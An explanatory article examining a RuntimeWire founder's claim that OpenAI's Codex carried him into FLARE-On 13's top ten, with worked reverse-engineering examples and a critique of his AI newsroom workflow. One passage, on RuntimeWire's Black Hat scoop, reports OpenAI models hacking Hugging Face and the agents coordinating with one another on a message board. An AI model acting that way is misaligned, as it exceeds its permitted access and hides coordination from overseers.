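# Ryan Merket's AI-assisted top-ten standing in the FLARE-On 13 reverse-engineering contest

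## What FLARE-On is and how a reverse-engineering puzzle is solved

On 25 September 2026, Ryan Merket, who runs the AI-written news site RuntimeWire, said he had reached the top ten of FLARE-On 13, Google's annual reverse-engineering contest, hours after it opened. He used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and said he had applied his newsroom's workflow to the puzzles.

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code its programmers wrote. Security analysts often have no alternative, because criminals do not publish the source code of their malware and many companies sell their software only in compiled form. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) cites a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, 46.5% of which come from vendors that release no source code. It also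 cites an estimate of about 732,000 new malicious samples a day.

### The contest

FLARE is a team of reverse engineers at Google who specialise in malware. It joined Google when the company bought the security firm Mandiant in 2022, and some of the contest's documents still carry Mandiant's name. The team has run FLARE-On every autumn since 2014. FLARE-On is a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, a security competition in which solving a puzzle reveals a secret text, the flag, which the player submits for credit. Players compete individually, although many other CTFs are for teams.

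The puzzles come in a fixed order and get harder. Under Mandiant's *Annual Flare-On Challenge Official Rules* for 2024, a newly registered player could download only the first one. Solving each puzzle unlocked the next, so nobody could skip a hard one and earn credit for later ones. Players therefore differ only in how many puzzles they have solved and how soon they solved them.

Anyone who solves every puzzle before the contest closes is a finisher and receives a prize, regardless of speed. The prize is small, valued at $20 in the 2024 rules. Finishers can also have their name or handle listed in a Hall of Fame on the contest's website.

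In *Announcing the 11th Annual Flare-On Challenge*, the contest's host, Nick Harbour (2024), said that year's contest would have ten puzzles. Windows programs would be the most common, but the puzzles would also cover Linux, JavaScript, the firmware that starts a computer, and a language for designing chips. The 2025 edition had nine puzzles and a canvas tote bag for finishers, and it ran for four weeks instead of the six weeks of earlier editions, according to Harbour's forum post *FLARE-On 12 Challenge Solutions* (nickharbour, 2025). Google announced that FLARE-On 13 would also run for four weeks, starting at 8 p.m. Eastern time on 25 September 2026.

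Much of the material comes from the team's regular work. Moritz Raabe wrote the seventh puzzle of 2025 and protected it with a technique from a malware sample he had analysed earlier that year, according to the notes for *10,000 DLLs and Too Much Math*, an episode of the team's podcast, Behind the Binary.

### Binaries and the tools for reading them

Source code is text with named variables and comments, and a programmer can read it more or less from top to bottom. A compiler turns it into a binary, a program file that a machine can run, and discards most of what made the code readable. A line that meant "if the password is right, open the file" becomes a handful of bytes that compare two numbers and jump to one address or another, with no sign that the comparison checks a password.

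A disassembler translates the bytes back into assembly language, a readable notation with one line for each machine instruction. The result stays close to what the machine does, but is long, and the purpose of any one line is rarely obvious. A decompiler goes further and rebuilds something resembling source code, with loops and conditions, though usually with invented names such as "var_3" in place of the lost ones. Part of that reconstruction is guesswork. In *CrackMeBench*, David and Gervais (2026) gave AI models small binaries to work on, with standing instructions to treat a decompiler's output as a hypothesis.

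A debugger lets the analyst stop a running program at a chosen instruction, inspect its memory, change a value and let it continue. The program in the second puzzle of 2019 contained a loop that would decrypt the flag, but a jump instruction always skipped the loop. Malware Unicorn, a reverse engineer who published a walkthrough of that year's contest, overwrote the jump with instructions that do nothing, and the program then displayed the flag.

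Malware writers and FLARE-On puzzle designers counter these tools with obfuscation, which makes a program harder to analyse without changing what it does. One method keeps part of the code encrypted until it runs, so a disassembler can't recover meaningful instructions from it. Another adds branches that look important but never execute. A program can also check whether a debugger is attached and behave differently if it finds one.

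### From file to flag

Many of the puzzles contain a checker, code that tests whether an input is correct. The simplest kind compares the input with a stored answer. The first puzzle of 2022 was a word-guessing game whose code compared the player's guess with the 58th entry in the game's word list. Elastic's *FLARE-ON 9 Solutions* gives the entry as "flareonisallaboutcats". Anyone who found that line of code could look up the word, type it in and receive the flag.

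Harder puzzles take more work, but a solver goes through much the same steps.

Solving a puzzle begins with identifying the file, because its name may mislead. The fourth puzzle of 2025 had a Windows program's file extension but would not start. *Flare-On 12 Write-Up* (SuperFashi, 2025), by a player who came sixth that year, traces the fault to the first byte. Windows programs begin with the letters MZ, and the M was missing. Solvers do this work inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer they can discard, because a contest about malware may well include files that do damage.

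Next the solver looks for the code that checks the input. A binary may contain thousands of functions, most of them ordinary library code, so readable text is a good place to start. If the program prints "wrong password", some instruction has to refer to that message, and the check that triggers it is probably nearby.

The solver then works out the rule: what the checker does to the input and what it compares the result with. In the third puzzle of 2019, an Android game about a virtual pet, Malware Unicorn found that the program released its flag only when three counters for the pet's mass, happiness and cleanliness stood at exactly 72, 30 and 0. Feeding, playing and cleaning each changed the counters by fixed amounts, so an accepted input could be calculated by hand. The answer was eight feeds, four plays and two cleans.

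Sometimes the rule is easy to state but far too big to work through by hand. The fifth puzzle of 2025 read sixteen characters and updated a number, its "state", after each one. In the branch that SuperFashi examined, a J led to state 2, a U to state 3 and an i to state 1, and any other character was a dead end. Each of those states had its own list of permitted characters. A correct input was a path of sixteen steps through the map of states, which was so large that SuperFashi's usual tool could not process the function containing it. But the branches followed a regular pattern in the machine code, so a script could extract the map.

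The last step is to give the computed input to the program and see whether the program accepts it. This usually settles whether the solution is right.

### A worked example

Suppose a program combines each byte of the flag a player enters with one secret byte, then compares the result with a row of bytes stored in the file. The stored row ends in 74 39 35 37. The solver has found the row and the comparison but not the secret byte, which the program computes in heavily obfuscated code.

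A byte is eight bits, and analysts write it as two hexadecimal digits, which run from 0 to 9 and then from A to F. Each letter and punctuation mark has a standard byte value: "m", for instance, is 6D. The combining operation in this example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which programmers use constantly because it is fast and easy to undo. XOR lines up two bytes and compares them bit by bit, giving 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. Applying the same key a second time restores the original. In symbols, with P for a byte of the flag, K for the key and C for the stored byte:

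P XOR K = C, and therefore C XOR K = P, and also P XOR C = K.

The last of these equations breaks the puzzle. Flags in FLARE-On have traditionally ended in "@flare-on.com", so the final letter should be "m". The solver knows P (6D) and C (37) for that position, and can calculate K:

- 6D is 0110 1101
- 37 is 0011 0111
- the XOR of the two is 0101 1010, which is 5A

If 5A really is the key, it must also decode the bytes that come before.

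| Stored byte | Key | Result | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 5A | 2E | . |
| 39 | 5A | 63 | c |
| 35 | 5A | 6F | o |
| 37 | 5A | 6D | m |

The first three rows are the real test, because the solver used only the last one to find the key. Going further back, the nine preceding bytes should be 1A 3C 36 3B 28 3F 77 35 34, which decode to "@flare-on". Everything before that is the part of the flag the solver did not know, and the same key decodes it. Had the other bytes come out as gibberish, the assumption of a single repeated key would have been wrong, and the solver would have gone back to the checker. (Someone who did not know the ending could still try all 256 possible keys and look for readable text. A computer does that in an instant.)

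Real puzzles have used similar schemes. Malware Unicorn used the known ending on the first puzzle of 2019, where the program XORed a 31-byte flag with a longer key made from two weapon names. One name was in the code as plain text. The program checked the other by XORing each character with the letter A and comparing the result with a stored sequence. This check works like the invented checker above, but with its key visible.

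The second puzzle of 2025 varied the key from one position to the next. Its checker took the name of the user logged in to the computer, XORed the first byte with 42, the second with 43 and so on, and compared the result with twenty stored bytes. The first stored byte was the letter "m", which becomes "G" when XORed with 42. Decoding the remaining bytes in the same way gave the name "G0ld3n_Tr4nsmut4t10n". This name was the key to a second cipher, whose output was the flag, ending in "@flare-on.com".

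### What an AI agent adds

SuperFashi already had help from AI with that puzzle. The program was in bytecode, an intermediate form of Python, and SuperFashi wrote that the usual decompilers did not yet support its version. So SuperFashi gave the disassembled listing to an AI model, which returned readable Python with comments. The code was not entirely correct, but it showed the logic. SuperFashi still had to recognise the XOR, then write and run the code to reverse it.

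An AI agent, which is a language model that runs tools, reads the results and chooses its next step, can take over those jobs too. Codex is one such agent. David and Gervais describe a simple version in which each of the model's replies contains one Linux command. Software runs the command in an isolated environment without internet access and returns the output to the model, which replies with another command. The environment includes standard reverse-engineering tools, such as a disassembler, a decompiler and a debugger, and lets the model write and run programs.

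On the invented puzzle, an agent might print the readable text in the file, decompile the function that uses the failure message, identify the XOR and write a short script that derives the key from the final "m". If the script produced nonsense, that output would appear in the model's next input, and the model could revise its interpretation of the checker and try again. The contest's format suits this loop rather well because a wrong guess is easy to detect.

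One of David and Gervais's own tasks resembles the example. It stores a row of encoded bytes and tests the input with XOR and a rotation, which shifts the bits of each byte around in a circle. Three models received it with a five-minute limit, and all solved it on their first submission. GPT-5.5 took 47 seconds and seven commands, Kimi K2 took 100 seconds and fifteen commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 took 118 seconds and nine commands.

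The source code of that task is 29 lines long, but later FLARE-On puzzles can be much larger. Sam Kim built the final puzzle of 2025 from 10,000 separate code libraries so that nobody could solve it without automating the work. Writing that automation is a large part of the work for a human player. An agent writes scripts routinely, so the puzzle's size should be less of an obstacle to it. But the puzzle also required some group theory and raising matrices to powers in modular arithmetic, and a solver had to recognise this from the compiled code before any script could help.

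## What Merket reported on opening night

Merket published a first-person article about his standing on RuntimeWire the night the contest opened. His evidence was a screenshot of the leaderboard showing a player called "merket" in ninth place with all nine numbered challenges solved. If FLARE-On ranks players with equal scores by speed, the eight players above him had solved all nine before he did.

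### Who did what

Merket said he supplied the puzzle files, managed the contest account and submitted the answers. He said Codex inspected the files, developed explanations of how they worked, wrote programs to analyse them and tested possible answers.

By Merket's account, the AI did a much larger share of the work than it had in SuperFashi's solution to the second puzzle of 2025. SuperFashi did the analysis after the first translation, whereas Merket lists that as Codex's work too. None of the tasks he lists as his own requires knowledge of assembly language.

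It is harder to tell how much Merket steered the agent. Someone who gives an agent files also types instructions, and a remark such as "look at the network recording first" could save an hour of work. A full transcript would show how often he made such suggestions, but he did not publish one.

### The methods he names

Merket mentions tracing embedded files, examining custom routines and analysing captured traffic, as well as using cryptography and number theory. These are all ordinary parts of reverse engineering, and one puzzle may need several of them.

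An embedded file is a file stored inside another one. A program might contain a picture, an archive or a second program, often compressed or encrypted so that it looks like random data. Many file types begin with fixed bytes (a ZIP archive usually starts with the letters PK), so the simplest way to find an embedded file is to search for those bytes. If encryption hides them, the solver has to find the instruction that reads the hidden data, follow what the program does to it, and copy the result once the program has unpacked it, and that result may contain another embedded file.

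Custom routines are functions the puzzle's designer wrote, rather than library code. Library functions usually have documentation, and some tools can recognise them automatically. A homemade cipher has neither advantage, so the solver reads it instruction by instruction, rewrites it in a language such as Python, and checks whether both versions give the same output for the same input.

Captured traffic is a recording of the data that computers sent each other over a network. A puzzle of this type may pair the recording with the program that produced the traffic, and an analyst investigating a break-in may have much the same two things. The messages are often encrypted. The program contains the encryption method and perhaps the key, or a way to derive it, so the solver needs both files.

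In a cryptography challenge, the solver's first job is usually to identify the cipher. Standard ciphers are fairly easy to spot in a binary because they often use well-known tables of constants. Breaking a good cipher directly is hopeless, so puzzle designers leave the key somewhere in the program or make a deliberate mistake in how the program uses the cipher. The solver has to find that key or mistake.

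Number theory comes in when a checker does arithmetic with remainders. Take an invented checker that multiplies each byte of the input by 17, divides the product by 256, keeps only the remainder and compares it with a stored byte. Dividing the stored byte by 17 will not generally recover the input, because the checker has discarded part of the product. But 17 × 241 is 4,097, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 256. Multiplying by 241 therefore cancels the multiplication by 17. If the stored byte is 61:

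- 61 × 241 = 14,701
- 14,701 divided by 256 leaves a remainder of 109
- 109 is the standard value of the letter "m"

Real puzzles can use numbers hundreds of digits long, and the solver may not be able to work out the multiplier that undoes the operation until they find a weakness in how the designer chose the numbers. A computer can then do the arithmetic quickly. The hard part is recognising from compiled code which mathematical problem the designer has set.

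### How Codex could tell that an answer was right

A language model can produce a wrong answer that looks right, especially in a contest whose flags have a familiar format, because the model can attach "@flare-on.com" to any phrase. Merket describes two checks that do not depend on how convincing an answer looks.

In one case, two independent decryptions gave the same result. This is strong evidence that the result is correct, because a wrong key normally produces nearly random bytes. Each byte has 256 possible values, so if the hidden text is twenty bytes long, the chance that two unrelated wrong decryptions match is 1 in 256²⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁸.

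That figure holds only if the two attempts are independent. Two programs that apply the same wrong key to the same data will always agree. Agreement is much stronger evidence when the attempts start from different encrypted copies of the text or recover the key in different ways.

In the other case, a puzzle's original, unmodified checker accepted an input that the analysis had generated. Acceptance by a rewritten or altered checker would be less reliable. An agent may rewrite a checker in Python to make it easier to experiment with, but if the agent has misread the code, the copy will contain the same error and may approve a wrong answer. A solver can also patch a binary to accept anything.

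How much an acceptance proves still depends on how much the checker tests. A checker that compares every byte of a password with a stored value accepts only the correct password. One that tests only a four-byte checksum of the input is much weaker, because about one random input in 4.3 billion would pass, and a program searching for passing inputs could find one that was not the intended answer. Designers can guard against this by using the input as a key to decrypt the flag, as in the second puzzle of 2025, so that a false match produces gibberish.

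The contest's website also tested the answers, because it gives credit only for the correct flag. If the screenshot is genuine, all nine answers were right, regardless of the earlier checks. Those checks matter more to how Merket and the AI divided the work, because they let him submit an answer with some confidence even if he had not followed the analysis behind it.

One challenge needed very little analysis because its README, a text file that usually explains how to use a download, contained the flag. In earlier contests these files revealed little. skyblue.team's *Flare-on 9 write-up* reproduces the README for Pixel Poker, a 2022 puzzle, which explains that the goal is to find the correct pixel and click it. The solver had to examine the program to learn which pixel that was. Opening every file before starting on the binary is a sensible habit, and here it was enough to find the flag,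 so solving this challenge is not evidence that Codex can reverse-engineer a program.

### How long it took

Besides the opening time, three times are available for that night. RuntimeWire gives the times the article was published and last updated. The third has to be calculated from Merket's post on X about reaching the top ten.

X gives every post a 64-bit number called a Snowflake ID, which encodes when the post was created, which server generated the number, and the post's place in the sequence for that millisecond. The server and sequence numbers occupy the last 22 bits, so dividing the ID by 2²² (4,194,304) and ignoring the remainder removes them. The result is the number of milliseconds from Twitter's chosen starting point in November 2010 to the post's creation. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970, the usual starting point for computer time.

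For Merket's post, the ID is 2103671282999177585:

- 2103671282999177585 ÷ 4,194,304 = 501,554,318,189, ignoring the remainder
- 501,554,318,189 + 1,288,834,974,657 = 1,790,389,292,846 milliseconds

This corresponds to 02:21:32 UTC on 26 September, which was still the evening of 25 September in the United States.

| Event | US Central time | UTC, 26 September | Time since opening |
|---|---|---|---|
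| Contest opens | 7:00 p.m. | 00:00 | 0 |
| Merket's X post | 9:21 p.m. | 02:21 | 2 h 21 min |
| Article appears | 9:35 p.m. | 02:35 | 2 h 35 min |
| Last update to the article | 3:34 a.m. | 08:34 | 8 h 34 min |

The post's time is the most trustworthy of the three because it comes from the post's ID, which X's servers generate and Merket could not choose. He was claiming a top-ten place less than two and a half hours into a four-week contest. He may not have solved all nine challenges by then, since a player might reach the top ten with fewer that early.

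The screenshot shows nine solves, but nobody outside RuntimeWire can tell when Merket took it. It may have been in the first version of the article or added in a later update. It is safe to conclude only that he had solved all nine by the last update, 8 hours and 34 minutes after the contest opened, which is an average of at most about 57 minutes per challenge. If he had already solved all nine when he posted on X, the average was under 16 minutes.

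### What the account leaves out

Merket documents the work on challenges 3 to 9 and on what he suspected was a bonus challenge. Challenges 1 and 2 are missing, but this matters little if FLARE-On 13 followed the usual order of difficulty, because the later challenges show more of what Codex can do. According to nickharbour, the first five puzzles eliminated most of the players in 2025, and those who got past them had a good chance of finishing.

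The lack of timestamped logs is more serious. With them, readers could see when each flag was found, how long Codex worked between instructions, and whether one hard puzzle took up most of the night. Merket doesn't give the model version either, and Codex can run on more than one OpenAI model, so another player couldn't be sure of using the same system to repeat the attempt. He also leaves out the cost, so readers can't tell whether the nine solves took something like $20 or $2,000, which would affect who could afford to do this.

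Merket gives no record of failed attempts. An agent that found the right answer at once would look the same on the leaderboard as one that first abandoned fifteen wrong theories. The difference would matter to a security analyst working on real malware, who has no website to confirm the answer.

The headline calls the result a "finish", although the contest still had four weeks to run. The word is defensible if it means completing the numbered challenges, but a reader could easily take it to mean a final placing. In the text, Merket calls the result a snapshot, which is more accurate because the leaderboard could still change.

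Merket published the article about himself, and the screenshot and X post are also his. Neither Google nor another contestant is known to have confirmed the placing. However, he gave a player name and a rank while the contest was running, so anyone with access to the leaderboard could have checked his claim that night.

Outsiders can examine SuperFashi's 2025 result much more closely. SuperFashi also published a screenshot and reported solving everything in around three days, but included a technical write-up of the puzzles. Google posted that year's binaries and official solutions after the contest, so a reader can repeat SuperFashi's steps on the same files and compare the answers.

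Merket could hardly have published that much detail on opening night without spoiling the puzzles for everyone else. He could still have named the model and reported the bill and the number of failed attempts without revealing any solutions.

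## The AI newsroom workflow that Merket says he reused

Merket said his method in the contest came from RuntimeWire, the news site he launched in May 2026 and runs alone with a group of AI agents. He has described the newsroom in far more detail than his contest night, and several journalists have also covered it. These accounts show which parts of the workflow could help someone reading a compiled program.

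### Merket's background

Merket's profile on Product Hunt, a site where people present and vote on new software, lists Meta, Reddit, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and Microsoft as former employers, according to hunted.space's page *Ryan Merket*. It gives no job titles or dates. In a WIRED profile, Kate Knibbs calls him a serial entrepreneur.

Neither mentions training in reverse engineering, work on malware or an earlier hacking contest. That doesn't prove he had no experience, since a one-line profile leaves out nearly everything. He can program. His essay *How I Built RuntimeWire* (2026) describes a site that runs on a few thousand lines of TypeScript, a language common in web development, but web developers seldom need to read assembly language.

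The closest thing to relevant experience is a story RuntimeWire published a few weeks before the contest. Alex Salkever, editor-in-chief of the Agentic AI Foundation and the Linux Foundation, describes how RuntimeWire took apart Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, and found signs of an unannounced meeting recorder called Project Parka. RuntimeWire switched on the recorder's feature flags, settings that developers use to hide unfinished features, but the recorder didn't appear. It then traced the surrounding code and concluded that Anthropic had built much of the supporting code but was holding back the feature itself. The article included cryptographic hashes of the files, which let other investigators confirm that they have the same version.

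RuntimeWire labelled the story as Merket's original reporting. Salkever points out that the story did not disclose whether Merket searched the files himself or had agents do it, though he thinks it very likely that agents did. Either way, Merket came to FLARE-On with some recent practice at reverse engineering or at directing agents to do it. Searching the files may have been much easier than solving a late FLARE-On puzzle, because many desktop applications consist largely of JavaScript, which an investigator can read as text without a disassembler.

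### How a story moves through RuntimeWire

Merket describes a three-stage pipeline that collects possible stories, selects some, and publishes them. He compares the agents to an assignment editor, a reporter and a copy desk, each with a narrow job.

Collection starts with a program that checks every 30 seconds which sources are due for a visit. These include news feeds, web pages and lists of accounts on X. Only one worker process can claim a source at a time, so two workers don't fetch the same material. When the program finds a promising post on X, it collects the author's whole thread, up to about 50 posts, because the first post rarely contains the full story. A simple text-matching rule then assigns a tentative category, such as funding or products. Merket treats this category as disposable, since a language model makes the real judgement later.

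The assignment editor takes up to 25 candidates at a time and discards anything older than about 48 hours. It sorts the candidates by type, removes duplicates and scores them on whether they are news. A report of a new funding round should score differently from a rewrite of yesterday's press release. In May this agent ran on GPT-5 mini, a small, fast OpenAI model.

The agents write and edit only the stories that pass. The software then adds tags, an image and links to the companies and people involved. It can publish a story immediately, which suits breaking news, or queue it for later.

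The software also checks that all data entering or leaving the server has the expected structure. This prevents some failures, such as an article without a headline, but it can't detect a false headline, so the agents and Merket have to check the facts.

Merket usually reads a story before it is published, but WIRED reported that if the agents decide it carries little legal risk, the AI editor can publish it and Merket reads it afterwards. According to RuntimeWire's own figures, which Salkever gives, about half the stories begin with something Merket spotted, and over a recent month he made the final decision on roughly six in ten. The other four in ten were presumably published on the AI editor's decision. That is hard to reconcile with the site's ethics statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*, that the pipeline "starts and ends with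 people".

Legal risk is also an odd test of which stories need a human reader, because some errors, such as a wrong figure in an article about a software update, are unlikely to get anyone sued.

### Output and cost

Mathew Ingram's *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI* reports figures that Merket sent journalists for RuntimeWire's first eleven weeks. The site published 1,627 articles and recorded 205,000 article pageviews, or about 21 articles a day and an average of 126 views per article. Merket says some stories get almost no readers and a few get tens of thousands.

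The published articles made up 2.3% of 71,796 stories. That total is probably the number of candidates the system collected, since the pipeline writes up a story only after approving it, although Ingram describes it as the number of stories the system wrote. If so, the agents reject about 43 items for every one they publish.

The site costs about $100 a day to run, or roughly $5 per article. This excludes Merket's labour, which he puts at 14 to 16 hours a day, according to Salkever.

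Those hours average 40 to 46 minutes for each of the 21 articles, though he presumably spends some of them on the software. Ingram notes that Merket published over 80 articles in a week when he was camping in Big Bend National Park and running the site from his phone by text message. As a rough comparison, that is a little over half the average rate, so the agents kept working while he did less, but his attention may have accounted for much of the normal output.

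### The Black Hat story

RuntimeWire's best-known story came from Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, in August 2026. OpenAI staff gave a surprise talk there about how the company's models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The speakers revealed that the agents had discussed the attack with each other on a message board.

Merket, who was not at the talk, told Gizmodo that he was scrolling through X when he saw a photo from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, with a QR code for the talk's live captions. He captured a transcript and gave it to RuntimeWire's agents, which researched, drafted, edited and fact-checked an article. By his account, the article appeared about six minutes after he sent the transcript, while the talk was still going on. WIRED, which had reporters in the room, published more than three hours later.

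The six minutes exclude the work Merket did himself. He noticed the photo, realised that the captions were a usable source and captured them. Without those steps, the agents would have had nothing to work on. He also hurried because he knew that reporters in the audience were competing for the story.

WIRED found that the article had a typo in its subheading and focused on the agents rebuilding a message board rather than the stranger fact that they had created one at all. WIRED had just lost the race, but readers could check these faults. Ingram, who has covered technology for many years, thought the article was clear and comprehensive and said he could not have told that AI wrote it.

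Both judgements can be right, because a fact-checking agent can compare each sentence with the transcript and find no error even if the article emphasises the wrong thing. The typo got through an editing stage that should have caught it. Merket also says he asks companies for comment before publication, but six minutes leaves very little time for a reply.

### What could carry over to a binary

The two jobs line up as follows, if FLARE-On 13 released its puzzles in a fixed order like earlier editions.

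| Newsroom step | Nearest equivalent in the contest |
|---|---|
| Collect items from feeds and X | None: Merket supplied the puzzle files |
| Remove old and duplicate items | None |
| Score the candidates and select stories | Very little: the contest sets the order |
| Research and write | Inspect the file, explain it and write programs to analyse it |
| Edit and check facts | Compare decryptions and run the original checker |
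| Publish | Submit the flag |

Most of the components that make RuntimeWire unusual are in the first three rows. Rejecting 43 items for each one published is useful when thousands arrive every week, but a FLARE-On player has one file to solve and cannot swap it for another. Scoring loosely resembles how a solver must choose which of several thousand functions in a large binary to read first, but RuntimeWire's scoring rules would not help with that because they are about newsworthiness.

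The working habits behind the later rows could transfer. One is to ask narrow questions, such as "which function decrypts the captured messages?" rather than "solve this puzzle". An agent can test its answer to a narrow question before going further, which helps because errors accumulate. If a solution depends on five findings, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An agent that tests each finding can fix a wrong one before building on it.

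RuntimeWire and the contest work also both used small programs. RuntimeWire uses a simple text-matching rule for a first guess and saves the language model for harder judgements. In the contest, Codex wrote programs to analyse the puzzles. A short script is better than a language model at trying 256 keys or searching a file for a fixed sequence of bytes.

Independent checking is the third candidate, but here the contest has a large advantage. Take an invented agent that has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt. If its attempts are independent and a reliable checker tests every answer, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

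1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, or 89%

Without a checker, the agent would have up to ten different answers and no sure way to pick one. Real attempts are not fully independent, since an agent that misreads a function once may well misread it again. Even so, a reliable checker makes a mediocre solver fairly good.

News stories get no such verdict. By August, RuntimeWire had issued three corrections in nearly 2,000 stories, according to WIRED. That rate is low, but it includes only errors that someone noticed and Merket accepted. Retractions are not a reliable measure of errors either, since Merket told WIRED that he had withdrawn some accurate stories about startups as a favour to the companies.

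### How much the workflow explains

Nothing Merket has published about the contest shows that he used RuntimeWire's software on the puzzles. He may have meant only that he directed Codex the way he directs his newsroom.

Coding agents already work in much the same way without a newsroom workflow, routinely writing small programs and testing repeatedly. The models that David and Gervais tested wrote scripts and tried their answers on the program, and three of them solved the XOR task in under two minutes. That task was far smaller than a late FLARE-On puzzle, so it does not show that plain Codex would have solved all nine.

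Specialised tools for reverse engineering also look rather different from RuntimeWire. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes a free, open-source project that connects Codex and similar agents to Ghidra, Hopper and IDA, three widely used programs for disassembling and decompiling binaries. The connection lets an agent inspect a binary and trace which functions call which others. Merket mentions no comparable tool in his description of his newsroom. There is no evidence that he used this project, and InfoQ's article appeared after the contest had opened.

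Merket's own experience is a more plausible contribution. He had spent four months working long days with AI agents and had learned to get original material quickly and give it to them. Someone with that practice may notice sooner that an agent is stuck, or give it a better first instruction. But a programmer who used Codex all day could acquire the same general skill at managing agents without running a news site.

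To separate the two explanations, someone could give the same version of Codex the same nine files, several times with only an instruction to find the flag and several times with Merket's instructions, then compare the number of solves and the time taken. Merket has not published his instructions, so nobody else can run the tests that use them. Until someone runs the full comparison, Codex's ordinary abilities are the likelier explanation for most of the result.

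## What FLARE-On's own records and rules show

Most people who register for FLARE-On don't finish it, even though they have several weeks. Solving every numbered puzzle would have put Merket in a small minority of registrants in any year for which the organisers have given figures.

### How many players finish

The first contest, in 2014, drew 7,140 participants, 226 of whom completed its seven puzzles, according to the organisers' announcement of the tenth contest, partly preserved in Malware News' *Celebrating a Decade of Reverse Engineering Fun*. Harbour (2023) counted 219 finishers among 4,767 registered users in the tenth contest (*Flare-On 10 Challenge Solutions*). About a day before the 2025 deadline, nickharbour gave 273 finishers among 4,139 registered users, so the final number may have been slightly higher.

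| Year | Puzzles | Players | Solved at least one | Finishers | Share of all players | Share of those who solved one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 7 | 7,140 | not given | 226 | 3.2% | – |
| 2023 | 13 | 4,767 | 2,718 | 219 | 4.6% | 8.1% |
| 2025 | 9 | 4,139 | 2,412 | 273 | 6.6% | 11.3% |

Harbour called the 2023 finishing rate the contest's lowest ever, but the 2014 figures give a lower one. The organisers may have counted differently, since the 2014 figure is for participants and the 2023 figure is for registered users. Even so, Harbour's claim is probably wrong, because some people register without taking part, and counting registrations in 2014 would normally make that year's rate even lower.

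Registration numbers are a poor measure of how many people competed. In 2023, 2,049 registered users did not solve the first puzzle, a two-digit combination lock with only 100 possible settings, which Harbour found curious. Most of them probably signed up and never tried. The finishing rate among players who solved at least one puzzle is a better guide to how hard a contest was. In 2025, about one in nine of those players finished.

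The rise between 2023 and 2025 can't safely be credited to AI, because the team set out to make the 2023 contest its hardest ever. That contest had four more puzzles than the 2025 one, and the difficulty rose sharply at the third puzzle.

Merket's claim is also about speed, and placing in the top ten is much harder than finishing. In a field like that of 2025, a player in ninth place would be ahead of 264 other finishers, and only about one in 460 registered players would rank that high.

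### How long high-ranked players took

SuperFashi (2024) reported in *Flare-On 11 Write-Up* finishing fifth that year in about five days. The same player finished sixth in 2025 in about three days. Frank Wu (2025) reported in *Sierra Flare* a time of 4 days, 21 hours and 33 minutes for the 2025 contest but gave no rank.

Merket had solved all nine puzzles at most 8 hours and 34 minutes after the opening, or 8.57 hours. Dividing the other players' times by that figure gives the following ratios:

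| Player | Contest | Place | Time | Multiple of 8 h 34 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperFashi | 2024 | 5th | about 120 h | 14 |
| Wu | 2025 | not given | 117 h 33 min | 13.7 |
| SuperFashi | 2025 | 6th | about 72 h | 8.4 |

The ratios would be larger if Merket finished well before the last update to his article.

A winning time would make a better comparison, but none is known for either year. In Behind the Binary's *Getting Ready for FLARE-On 12*, Harbour and Blas Kojusner, who also writes puzzles for the contest, discussed how fast the first finisher was and how long successful players took on average. The episode's notes call the first finisher's speed "blazing" but give no number.

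### Why the ratio does not measure AI's effect

The figure of 8.4 compares two people who solved different puzzles, in different years, with different amounts of help.

The puzzles alone could explain much of it. The 2022 contest had eleven, including at least one for old Macintosh computers with Motorola 68k processors (Harbour, 2022, *Announcing the 9th Annual Flare-On Challenge*). SuperFashi's average time per puzzle fell by a third, from about twelve hours across ten puzzles in 2024 to about eight hours across nine in 2025. Wu, who played in both years, thought the 2025 puzzles were a bit easier. Nobody has published a comparison of the 2026 puzzles with earlier ones, but at least one 2026 puzzle took almost no work because the flag was in its README.

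Elapsed time also includes sleep. Merket needed to stay up for one night at most, but a player who takes three days and sleeps eight hours a night has only 48 waking hours, which cuts the ratio from 8.4 to 5.6 before counting meals or a job.

The earlier players also used AI. SuperFashi used it to turn bytecode into readable Python, and Wu described getting help from OpenAI's GPT models on five of the nine puzzles in 2025.

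Two of those five needed little from Wu. The third puzzle was a PDF file, which Wu gave to the model to get the flag. For the sixth, Wu unpacked a Python program, ran it through an online decompiler and gave the result to the model. The program built its encryption key from primes produced by a weak random number generator. The model worked out the generator's hidden setting, reproduced the eight primes and decrypted the message without further instruction.

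Wu and GPT-5 worked together more closely on the last three puzzles. In the seventh, Wu saw that most of the code was a distraction that kept reading and writing a few global variables (values that any part of a program can use) that never affected the encryption. GPT-5 wrote a script to trace everything that depended on four of those variables. Wu then replaced the hundreds of thousands of traced instructions with ones that do nothing, which left the remaining code readable.

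The eighth challenge required a 25-digit passcode. Each digit in each position contributed a fixed number to a running total, and the program accepted the passcode if the total matched a target. Wu used a debugger to collect all 250 numbers without fully understanding the code that produced them. There were still 10²⁵ possible passcodes, too many to try. GPT suggested choosing one digit at a time and giving up on a partial passcode as soon as the remaining digits could no longer bring the total to the target. The search took about a second.

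The ninth puzzle, by Sam Kim, had 10,000 libraries, and the player had to find the order in which the program should load them. Loading one library could also load others it depended on. In each round, the program added the round number to the total of each library it had loaded. The player had only the final totals to work from.

A version with three libraries shows how to recover the order. Suppose that A loads itself, B and C; B loads itself and C; and C loads only itself. Call the rounds in which the program picks them a, b and c. The final totals are then:

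- for A: a
- for B: a + b
- for C: a + b + c

If the totals are 2, 2 and 3, then a is 2, b is 0 and c is 1. The rounds start at 0, so the order is B, C, A. The method starts with the library that the fewest others load and subtracts what is already known at each step. Wu described the full problem to GPT-5, which identified it as a case of Möbius inversion, a general technique for undoing such sums, and wrote the code. Wu had already done the reverse engineering needed to state the problem.

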